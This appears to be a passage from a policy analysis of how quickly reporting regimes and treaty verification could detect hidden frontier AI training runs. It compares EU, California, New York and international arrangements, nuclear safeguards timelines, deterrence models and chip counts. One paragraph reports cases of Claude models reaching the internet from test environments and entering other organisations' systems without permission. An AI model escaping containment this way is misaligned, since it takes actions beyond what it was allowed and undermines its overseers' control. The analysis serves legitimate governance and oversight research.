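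The second condition can make the notice due much earlier. Suppose a company plans a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, spread evenly over 90 days. The run passes the threshold on day 18, so if the company waited until then, it could file as late as day 32. But the company knows the plan before the run starts, so the notice is due no later than day 14. The Commission would hear about the run with more than two months of training left.

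The notice must show that the model meets the threshold. The Commission can also ask for technical records, including the total computation, the training time and the energy consumed. Officials must protect any trade secrets they receive. The public gets a list of the models, which the Commission must keep up to date. However, the Act sets no deadline for adding a model and does not require the list to give the size of a training run.

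The notice would leave two large gaps if a treaty copied it. The Act covers companies that put models on the EU market and excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government training a model for its armed forces would have nothing to report. The threshold is also ten times the size at which the MIRI draft bans training, so a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would be a serious violation of that draft but would not trigger the European presumption.

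Companies must also report serious incidents involving these models "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice published in 2025 sets specific deadlines, counted from when the company becomes aware of the incident: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The Act does not require anyone to publish these reports.

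### Incidents: days for officials, a year for the public

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban. It sets deadlines for reporting incidents but does not require a company to tell anyone that it has started a training run. A company has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

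A report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short statement of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a model without the theft being reportable. The European code calls for a report of the same theft within five days.

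Some recent events would probably have fallen outside the definition too. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. The public knows about them because Anthropic chose to disclose them. SB 53 would not have required a report unless there had been an injury, damage on a catastrophic scale, or a model deceiving its developer to escape control. An early-warning system needs reports of cases like these, in which a model does something alarming but nobody is hurt.

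SB 53 is more useful for unreleased models. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Companies can use a model in-house before releasing it, so officials could learn about an unreleased model from the summaries. Only staff with a specific need to know may read them.

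The public can't use California's open-records law to obtain either the summaries or the incident reports. Instead, from 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report of anonymised totals. An incident that occurs just after one report comes out won't appear until the next, about a year later. CalMatters (2025) noted that the reports won't identify the models involved, although readers may be able to guess because so few companies are covered. The office may pass individual reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but the law doesn't list any foreign government or international body as a recipient.

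New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has a shorter deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments bring the law closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so as of December 2026 no company has had to file under it.

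Under the text on the New York State Senate website, companies have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred and, as in California, 24 hours if someone's life is at risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists what a report must contain, which is the same four items that California requires. New York also exempts the reports from its open-records law. The state's first yearly summary, also anonymised, is due in 2028, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

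New York's officials may therefore learn of an incident 12 days sooner than California's, but the public will wait about the same time in both states. Both deadlines start when the company recognises what has happened, so neither limits how long an incident can go unnoticed.

IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a White House order meant to curb state laws of this kind through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York finished amending its law after the order appeared. However, California's SB 53 lets companies follow a federal rule instead if the state designates it as equivalent, even if that rule doesn't require them to report anything to California. The state could then stop receiving incident reports altogether.

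The federal government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. On 9 September, a group of advocates was still asking the president to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026), so outsiders could not yet see the rules of the review or its results.

### What the promises of autumn 2026 would release

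Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. In Mascellino's summary, the accord has four layers: companies set up controls on their models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks again, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them. Under the accord, those reports do not go to the government or the public. None of the four layers requires Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, to report where its chips went.

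The companies later agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due a month later. The companies have promised to announce only the roadmap, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

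The Paris Call of 9 November is more ambitious about sharing information than the laws in California, New York and the EU, none of which has as broad a duty to share warnings. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls tangible results on incident reporting and verification urgent. The full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits governments, researchers and developers to early-warning systems and calls rapid alerts essential. It also covers "material precursor signals of serious harm", which is broad enough to include a dangerous training run that has not yet hurt anyone.

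In the Paris Call, signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but they set no deadline or reporting format and name no body to receive an alert. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call lacks effective enforcement.

The public would get the "non-sensitive" findings of model evaluations, in a standard format and a shared repository. Evaluations test what a model can do, so their results could show that a company has a powerful new model, but they need not include how or when the company trained it. The signatories would decide what counts as sensitive.

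The Call's membership is a further limitation. On 10 November, Government.nl listed nine governments and nine companies as members, but not the United States or China. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies to have signed both the Call and the White House accord. An alert system without the United States and China, which would lead the MIRI coalition, could still spread useful warnings, but the two countries could not use it to check on each other.

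### Could the published data reveal a training run?

| Arrangement | Reporting interval | Filing time | Detail in the report | Who sees the detail | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-centre database | Calendar year | By 15 May of the next year | Energy, water and installed power for each site | Commission; the country where the site is | Totals by country; the first analysis came 18 months after the year ended |
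| EU AI Act: large models | One notice per model above 10^25 FLOP | Two weeks | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | Commission | A list of models, with no deadline |
| EU AI Act: incidents | One report per incident | 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | What happened and how the company responded | Commission and, where appropriate, national authorities | No required publication |
| SB 53: incidents | One report per incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | Date, reasons and a short statement | State officials; federal government if they pass it on | Yearly anonymised totals from 2027 |
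| SB 53: internal use | Three months, or the developer's own schedule | On the same schedule | Summary of risk assessments | State staff with a need to know | Nothing |
| RAISE Act: incidents | One report per incident | 72 hours; 24 if life is at risk | Date, reasons and a short statement | A new state office | Yearly anonymised totals from 2028 |
| White House accord | None set | None set | Findings on safety controls | The company's board committee | A roadmap, due by 31 December 2026 |
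| Paris Call | None set | "Timely" | Incidents and early signs of harm | Whoever the signatories choose to tell | Non-sensitive evaluation findings |

The EU's energy totals could not reveal an individual training run. A run drawing 100 megawatts for 90 days would use 216 gigawatt-hours, but the country's total would combine this with the electricity for a popular chatbot or a new cloud service. The totals weren't designed to separate training from other uses, and the distinction hardly matters for energy policy. The Commission's confidential figures are better, because a jump of that size would stand out at most individual sites, but the Commission might not receive them until more than a year after the run began.

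The AI Act's public list could reveal that a training run had taken place, since a model above the threshold should appear on it. The list exists to identify models that face extra duties, so it does not have to show when a model was trained or how far its training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The confidential notice is the only existing report that could reveal a run in progress, and the drafters intended it to reach the Commission early. A treaty could use almost the same wording, with a lower threshold and no exemption for armed forces.

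California and New York will publish incident totals that reveal nothing about training, and neither legislature intended them to. Both states also require companies to publish a separate report when they release a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so outsiders can tell by the release date that a training run of that size took place. They would not learn about a model that a company keeps for its own use or a military model that a country hides, because neither is released.

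The White House accord would not reveal a training run either, because it aims to make companies check their own controls. An alert under the Paris Call could reveal one if a signatory regarded the run as an early sign of harm and chose to share that publicly. The Call was designed to provide warnings of incidents, not to count training runs.

Nearly all of this data comes from companies reporting on themselves. Fines or reputation may keep a business honest about an accident, but a state breaking a treaty has much more to hide and can order its companies to keep quiet. Electricity use is the easiest of these figures to check from outside, since the grid operator usually has its own meter readings. A secretariat with access to those readings could catch a false energy report, unless the site generated its own power.

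## How soon must a warning come?

Since the late 1970s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had explicit deadlines for noticing that a country has diverted uranium or plutonium from civilian sites. How quickly its inspectors must notice depends on how long the country would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency calls this the conversion time. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) gives these estimates and goals:

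| Starting material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same materials in fresh compounds, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

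The estimates assume that the violating country has already built its secret workshops, practised on dummy parts and finished the non-nuclear components, so it lacks only the nuclear material. The goals apply to roughly the amount needed for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, and inspectors plan their visits to catch a country that takes that much at once. The IAEA's 2022 edition keeps the same conversion times.

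Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argues that a one-month detection goal is too long to catch weapon-making in progress and too short for diplomacy. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, accepts the estimate of 7 to 10 days for metal, because Los Alamos apparently made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. That makes a month at least three times too long. He also doubts that the agency's staff could even write a report and get it through their board to the UN Security Council within a month. He adds that limited money and resistance from member countries kept actual inspections less frequent than the goals required.

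A deadline at least makes a lapse official. The agency's inspectors stopped work in Iran when Israel attacked in June 2025. IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that the agency wrote to Iran on 30 July to say that a check of its highly enriched uranium was overdue under the one-month goal. Nothing forced Iran to comply. The journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein reports in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) that the agency still could not verify the stockpile in November 2026, 17 months after the attack.

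### From bomb parts to trained models

For AI, the closest equivalent to conversion time is the time from the start of a forbidden training run to a finished model. A cautious secretariat would again assume a prepared violator, with chips installed, code tested and data ready. The starting point matters as much as it does for uranium. A country that first has to build a gigawatt-scale data centre needs about two years, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. A country with a working data centre needs only the time for the run, and may need much less if it starts from an existing model, because someone has already done most of the training.

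The comparison with nuclear safeguards is weaker for evidence left after the fact. A monthly inspection can detect plutonium that went missing three weeks earlier, but every chip is still in its rack after a training run ends, so counting chips would not reveal the run.

The IAEA also allows longer intervals in countries where it is satisfied that there are no secret nuclear facilities, since there would be nowhere to process diverted material. That concession would be harder to justify for AI, because a declared data centre can do the prohibited work without any secret facility.

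### How long training runs last

A table of notable models compiled by Epoch AI includes 13 that used more than 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit. The six largest, all above 10^25 FLOP, took between 89 and 104 days to train. OpenAI's GPT-4 took 95 days, and xAI's Grok 3 took 90, though it used about 17 times as much computation. Training times for the other seven varied far more, from 14 days for Meta's video model Movie Gen to 180 days for the language model Falcon-180B, and four of them took less than seven weeks.

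In a separate analysis of 38 large language models, Epoch AI found that training times at the frontier had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. The six largest runs in the table, which date from March 2023 to February 2025, do not show this growth, and the last was slightly shorter than the first. Over those two years, companies got their extra computation from more and better chips.

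Three months is therefore an industry habit and could change. The time a run takes depends on how many chips work on it. The table below again assumes that chips run at half their theoretical speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The first column of times uses the MIRI draft's ceiling for further training of older models.

| H100-equivalents on the run | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
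| 16, the largest unregistered cluster | 73 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 12,480, the hypothetical data centre | 2 hours | 22 hours | 94 days |
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 1.5 million, the largest known site | 1 minute | 11 minutes | 19 hours |

The bottom row gives the theoretical minimum time for a run at Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis. A real run would be slower because chips lose time exchanging results and one run cannot use an unlimited number of them efficiently. Even at a fifth of the theoretical speed, the site would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in four days.

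At large sites, nobody could count on noticing a run and stopping it before it crossed 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring approval before a run starts. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would leave weeks or months for a warning at most sites, though not at the very largest.

Further training of a finished model may leave the least time for a warning. Epoch AI's table excludes models made by fine-tuning an existing one, so its figure of about three months does not apply here. Under the MIRI draft, 16 unregistered chips could reach the lower limit for improving an old model in 73 days. Daley points out that a reasoning model can also gain new abilities without a new training run if it is allowed to compute for longer when it answers, so a secretariat that watched only for training would get no warning of them.

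### Why very long runs stop paying

A violator with few chips could instead run a small hidden cluster for years. Progress elsewhere limits how long that is worthwhile. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, imagine a developer with a fixed budget who wants to do as much computation as possible by a deadline T. Starting early gives the chips more time to work, while starting late means buying better chips. If computing power per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, a run that starts at time S completes an amount of computation proportional to

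e^(gS) × (T − S)

The first factor is the quality of the chips and the second is how long they run. Waiting slightly longer raises the first by a proportion g and lowers the second by a proportion 1/(T − S). The gain and the loss balance when

T − S = 1/g

A developer who runs for longer than this loses to one who starts later with better chips.

Sevilla and colleagues estimated that hardware was improving at a rate of 0.281 a year, which limits the useful length of a training run to 3.6 years. Training methods also improve, and a run that starts later can use the newest ones. Adding their estimated rate of 0.541 a year for methods cuts the limit to 1.2 years. Using newer estimates, in which methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35 times, Epoch AI calculates a limit of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. The claim that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile is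 based on this calculation. Frontier runs would reach the limit around 2027 if they kept lengthening by a factor of 1.4 a year. The dashboard's latest figure for hardware improvement, 1.49 times a year, would lower the limit to eight months.

A treaty that slowed progress would raise it. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, adds the growth of spending to the other two rates and compares current conditions with a treaty like MIRI's:

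| | Chips, per dollar | Methods | Spending | Sum of continuous rates | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1.37× a year | 3× | 3.5× | 2.67 | 4.5 months |
| MIRI-style treaty | 1.06× | 1.5× | 1.03× | 0.49 | 740 days |

Parshall's figure for today is about half of Epoch AI's, mainly because Epoch AI leaves out spending. Epoch AI reasons that developers can add newly bought chips during a run. The treaty figure is much longer because a violator gains little by waiting when chips, methods and budgets barely improve.

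Inspectors would then have longer to find a hidden site, and Parshall uses two years as the target. The largest unregistered cluster needs about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so it could only just finish a banned run before the run stopped being worthwhile.

The formula gives only an upper limit on the length of a training run, but a secretariat has to plan for the shortest run. The formula assumes that the developer wants the most computation for the money, while a government racing to get ahead might pay extra to finish sooner. Sevilla and colleagues note that developers who rent chips have reason to wait until just before the deadline and then train very briefly on a great many of them.

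### Adding up the delay

Designers of a reporting system can compare these run lengths with the delay that its rules create. In the worst case, a violation starts on the first day of a reporting interval. Nobody outside the site learns of it until the interval ends, the secretariat has received and processed the report, and any embargo has expired:

detection delay = reporting interval + filing and processing time + embargo

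Suppose sites report quarterly, filing and processing take 30 days, and a 90-day embargo follows. The delay is 90 + 30 + 90 = 210 days. If the forbidden run lasts 90 days and governments need 14 days to respond, the warning must come by day 76. It arrives 134 days too late, when the finished model is four months old. Without the embargo, the delay is 120 days, and the warning still arrives a month after the run ends. If processing were also instant, the quarterly report would arrive on the day the run finished.

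The next table tests other timetables against three runs. The 21-day run is as long as one that ByteDance reported in 2024, and the 740-day run matches Parshall's limit under a treaty. Each comparison allows 14 days to respond.

| Reports | Filing and processing | Embargo | Total delay | 21-day run: warning by day 7 | 90-day run: by day 76 | 740-day run: by day 726 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
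| Yearly | 135 days | None | 500 days | Too late | Too late | In time |
| Quarterly | 30 days | 90 days | 210 days | Too late | Too late | In time |
| Monthly | 14 days | None | 44 days | Too late | In time | In time |
| Weekly | 3 days | None | 10 days | Too late | In time | In time |
| Daily | 1 day | None | 2 days | In time | In time | In time |

The first row follows the filing timetable of the EU's data-centre database. That timetable would be fast enough only for a run lasting well over a year.

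The formula assumes that a run shows up in the first report that covers any part of it. But a violator could start shortly before a quarter ends, so that the first report contains too little of the run for anyone to notice. If a run takes 20 days to visibly change a quarterly figure, the worst delay in the 210-day system rises to almost 230 days. How visible a run is depends on its size and on how coarse the figures are. The average delay would be shorter if the violator started on a random day, but a violator who knows the timetable has reason to choose the start date with the longest delay.

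Measurement takes little of this time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a test using a power meter catches most hidden training within a day. With the most successful disguise tested, about one run in seven was still undetected after a day, but the disguise required 93 per cent more computation. On the same chips, that would lengthen a 90-day run to 174 days and give the secretariat more chances to find it.

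The 14-day response time is an assumption, and whether it is realistic depends on who is cheating. Under the chemical treaty's rules, 120 hours' notice and a 24-hour visit would take six days, leaving eight for governments to study the evidence and decide what to do. If a company is cheating, its government can order it to shut down a run within hours. If the government itself is cheating, other states have to persuade or coerce it, and Cochran thought a month was too short for that.

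### Stopping a run, containing a model, punishing a state

A warning that comes too late to stop a run may still be useful. Governments might contain the finished model before anyone copies or deploys it, or punish the violation to deter the next one. Each purpose has its own deadline:

| Purpose | The warning is in time if | Latest day for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | Delay + response time is no more than the length of the run | 76 |
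| Contain the model | Delay + response time is no more than the length of the run plus the time before copying or deployment | 136, if the model stays on site for 60 days |
| Punish the violation | The expected penalty still outweighs the gain | No fixed day |

Stopping a run on its last permitted day achieves less than the table implies, because developers save copies of a model throughout training. If a 90-day run is stopped on day 76, the developer still has a model with 84 per cent of its training. If the aim is to keep a dangerous capability from existing at all, the warning has to arrive well before then.

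The deadline for containment depends on what the violator wants. A company that has broken a rule but plans to sell its model may spend weeks testing it first, during which a government can forbid the release. A state that wants the model for itself can copy it on the day training ends. Llama 3.1-405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. According to Parshall, the MIRI draft treats clusters as one if the connection between them is faster than 25 gigabits a second. At that speed, copying the model would take less than five minutes. Against such a state, containment adds almost nothing to the time available for stopping the run.

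### Does late detection still deter?

Daley regards a finding that comes after training as information, not a warning, so he wants checks during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance, such as suspending access to markets. But late detection can still deter violations, just as drivers slow down for speed cameras even though the fine may arrive weeks after the offence.

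A result in a 1996 textbook by Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty, which Parshall applies to hidden AI sites, supports the reply. Let P be the probability that inspectors catch a violation, G the gain to a violator who escapes, and F the penalty for one who does not. A rational state cheats only if

P < G / (G + F)

A 50 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter a violation if the penalty equals the gain, but inspectors need a 90 per cent chance if the gain is nine times the penalty. The formula does not include time, so a secretariat certain to find the violation after 210 days would deter as well as one certain to find it after two days.

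However, the formula assumes that a violator who is caught loses the gain. That is true of a smuggler whose goods are seized at the border, and roughly true of a training run that inspectors stop early. A state that has already copied its model pays the penalty and keeps the model. Its expected profit is then G − P × F, and it cheats whenever P < G / F. The difference is large:

| Penalty | Chance of detection needed if the violator loses the gain | Chance needed if the violator keeps it |
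|---|---|---|
| Three times the gain | 25% | 33% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 100% |
| Half the gain | 67% | No chance is high enough |

Late detection can therefore deter a company facing a fine several times its profit, or a state that values trade over one extra model. Daley's distinction is too sharp in those cases. It does hold for a state that expects a decisive advantage from AI, which is the kind of state a treaty on advanced AI most needs to deter. No sanction would outweigh the gain for such a state, so only stopping the training run would help.

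Researchers who model nuclear inspections as games have treated time in several ways. Avenhaus and Zamir, in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, begin with a model in which detection time does not matter, as in the textbook formula. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, make the inspector's loss proportional to the time between violation and detection, so a 210-day delay is 21 times as bad as a 10-day delay. Avenhaus and Canty (2005), in *Playing for time*, study a similar game in which the violator tries to delay detection. In a conference presentation, Krieger and colleagues give the violator the same reward for a late inspection as for no detection, which expresses Daley's position numerically.

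For AI, the right way to describe the loss from a late warning depends on what the warning is for. A steadily growing loss fits a model already in use, which may do more harm, or bring its owner more benefit, with every month that passes. If governments must stop a training run before a particular day, the all-or-nothing version fits better.

Games of this kind also show that unpredictable timing can shorten the delay without more inspections. Suppose a secretariat receives a full report at the end of each 90-day quarter and can make one extra check in between. If the check always falls on day 45, a violator can start on day 0 or just after the check and have about 45 days undetected. Now suppose the secretariat picks the day at random, so that the probability of having made the check by a fraction t of the quarter is

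−ln(1 − t)

This reaches certainty at t = 0.63, or day 57. A violator who starts at any point in those 57 days has an average of 90/e, or 33 days, before discovery, and one who starts later has less time.

The advantage disappears if the violator can see the check happen. A violator who waited for the inspector to leave and started the next morning would have an average of 57 days under the random plan, which is worse for the secretariat than a fixed visit on day 45. Random checks therefore suit remote meter readings that the site cannot notice. They lower only the average, so an unlucky secretariat could still miss a short run. The calculation assumes that a check always finds a violation. Rothenstein and Zamir extend such single-inspection models to allow for missed violations and false alarms.

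A penalty deters cheating only if the other side can still carry it out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development, each threatening to resume if the other cheats. In the main example, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch the halted leader, so the leader has to find out and restart within that time. The response window is what remains of the 12 months after subtracting any delay in putting the response into practice. The agreement is worth its monitoring costs to both countries only if this window is at least 6.89 months.

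If late reports shorten the window in the same way, they can add at most 5.1 months (about 155 days) of delay on the first day of the pause, so the 210-day system would fail immediately. The tolerable delay then shrinks because both countries keep adding chips, which Gan assumes double in computing power every six months. By month 18.9, the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months and no reporting delay is tolerable. A rival with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

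Gan's figures, including the 155 days, come from an illustrative scenario. The direction of the effect is more reliable. If computing power keeps growing during a pause, a delay that is acceptable in the first year may be too long in the second. The slower growth that Parshall assumes under a MIRI-style treaty would give governments more time.

Slower growth would also make successful cheating more valuable. Parshall notes that the rates that limit the length of a run also determine how quickly its results lose value. In the 210-day example, the warning comes 120 days after the model is finished. By then, the computation behind the model would have lost about 58 per cent of its value at today's rates, but only 15 per cent under the treaty.

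## How large must a violation be to show in totals, bands or rounded figures?

Even a timely report won't help detect a violation that barely changes its figures. The size of the change depends on how many chips the prohibited training run needs and how many chips the published figure covers. Treaty proposals set their limits in FLOP, so the first step is to convert those limits into numbers of chips.

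### From FLOP to chips

The total computation in a run is

FLOP = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that training achieves, which is well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, one chip performs

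989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore needs about 325 H100s for 90 days, and a run of 10^26 needs about 32,500.

It is easy to get the chip's speed wrong by a factor of two, because the speed depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the rule of thumb that halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* rates the H100 at about 15,800 on a scale that multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits. Dividing by 16 gives 988 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, which confirms the figure above. The run times in the previous section assumed 8-bit arithmetic at half the theoretical speed, which is 2.5 times as fast as the assumption here. A secretariat should plan for the faster speed, since a violator would want to use it.

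The thresholds vary even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the limits in several proposed agreements. They include MIRI's ban at 10^24 FLOP, a limit at 10^25 from Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, and bans at 10^27 in separate plans by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre.

| Size of run | H100s needed for 90 days, 16-bit at 40% | H100s needed, 8-bit at 50% | Where the threshold appears |
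|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 325 | 130 | MIRI ban |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 1,300 | Al Ramiah ban; EU notification |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 13,000 | California and New York laws |
| 10^27 FLOP | 325,000 | 130,000 | Miotti and Aguirre bans |

Miotti and Aguirre also propose speed limits of 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100 chips running at full 16-bit speed. A chip inventory is enough to check a speed limit, but checking a limit on total computation also requires knowing how long the chips ran.

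### How many chips are there?

Koopmanschap and Barten take their counts from Epoch AI, which estimated that 20.2 million leading AI chips existed worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

They describe these as chips, but the numbers are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* puts Chinese companies' holdings at 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to the 1.12 million figure. The number of physical chips in China must be much higher. According to a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's customs research (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*), China holds about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 per cent by computing power. Chinese companies rely more on slower chips, partly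 because of export controls.

The slip is easy to make because the two units happen to give nearly the same world total. Companies had shipped roughly 20 million physical chips by late 2025. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* shows that Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5 per cent of the total, so the industry shipped about 4.5 million that quarter. If shipments grew 2.5-fold a year, they came to about 13 million for all of 2025. Epoch AI found that the world stock tripled that year, so those 13 million made up two-thirds of a stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

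A treaty's choice of unit affects which violations show in reported totals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 H100-equivalents. A country that reported only the number of physical chips could replace 1,000 H100s with 1,000 TPUv7s, which have more than twice the computing power, without changing its reported total.

These figures are already old. If quarterly sales kept growing at 2.5 times a year, the stock would have reached about 33 million H100-equivalents by the end of June 2026 and about 50 million by December. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large data centres had the capacity of about 12 million H100s, roughly 27 per cent of the world's deployed computing power. That implies a higher stock, 44 million in July, but the true number may be lower because some of those sites were still under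 construction. The examples that follow use 50 million for the world and 10 per cent of that, 5 million, for China.

Neither number is precise. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90 per cent ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central estimate. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about China. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into the country by the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000. The 1.12 million excludes these chips. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, which would be about 1.25 million H100s at 1.2 kilowatts each. The gap between the low and high ends of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is 1.3 million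 H100-equivalents, enough for 40 hidden clusters of 32,500.

Knowing who owns a chip is also not enough to locate it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI knew who owned 78 per cent of the 20.2 million chips but had located the data centres for only 15 per cent. The owner may not be the user either, since cloud companies own most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic train on. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that about a million chips remain unaccounted for, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s could perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, which would break every ban in the table.

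### Totals, rounded figures and bands

Suppose a government secretly moves chips from its declared data centres to a hidden one, enough for one forbidden run. The next table shows how much this would change published figures. It includes the hypothetical country from the first section, with 412,480 H100-equivalents, and its provincial data centre, with 12,480.

| Published figure | 325 chips removed (10^24 FLOP) | 3,250 removed (10^25) | 32,500 removed (10^26) |
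|---|---|---|---|
| World total, 50 million | Falls 0.0007% | Falls 0.007% | Falls 0.07% |
| China's total, 5 million | Falls 0.007% | Falls 0.07% | Falls 0.7% |
| Hypothetical country's total | Falls 0.08% | Falls 0.8% | Falls 8% |
| Same total, rounded to 10,000 | 3% chance of any change | 33% chance | Certain to change |
| Same total, rounded to 100,000 | 0.3% chance | 3% chance | 33% chance |
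| Provincial site, band of 10,000 to 100,000 | No change | Drops a band | More chips than the site has |

None of these losses would show in a world total. A national total could show the loss of 32,500 chips in a country with a few hundred thousand, but not in China or the United States. Even the loss of 325,000, enough for a run of 10^27, would lower China's total by only 6.5 per cent.

The percentages for rounding assume that the exact total is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding points. A rounded figure changes only when the exact one crosses the halfway mark, so the chance of a change is the number of chips removed divided by the rounding unit. But a government knows its own exact total, so it can work out how many chips it can remove without changing the rounded figure. The hypothetical country's 412,480 rounds to 410,000 and would until it fell below 405,000, so the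 government could remove 7,480 chips. If it rounded to the nearest 100,000, it could remove 62,480, nearly enough for two runs of 10^26 at once.

With size bands, the size of the change that can go unnoticed depends on where a site falls within its band. The provincial site could grow eightfold within its band, but would drop out of it after losing 2,481 chips. A site with 95,000 chips could lose 85,000 unnoticed, but adding 5,000 would put it in the next band. A site in the middle, with about 32,000, could either triple in size or shrink by two-thirds without changing bands. An operator can therefore hide the most expansion at a site near the bottom of a band, and the most diversion of chips at a site near the top.

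China has a real site close to such an edge. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has roughly 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, which has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The campus would therefore have about 105,000. If it lost slightly more than 5,000, it would fall below 100,000 and its declaration would have to change. But an estimate from satellite images could easily be wrong by 5,000, so outsiders could not tell which band was correct. If China declared the campus's three zones as separate sites, and they were of similar size, each would fall well within the band from 10,000 to 100,000.

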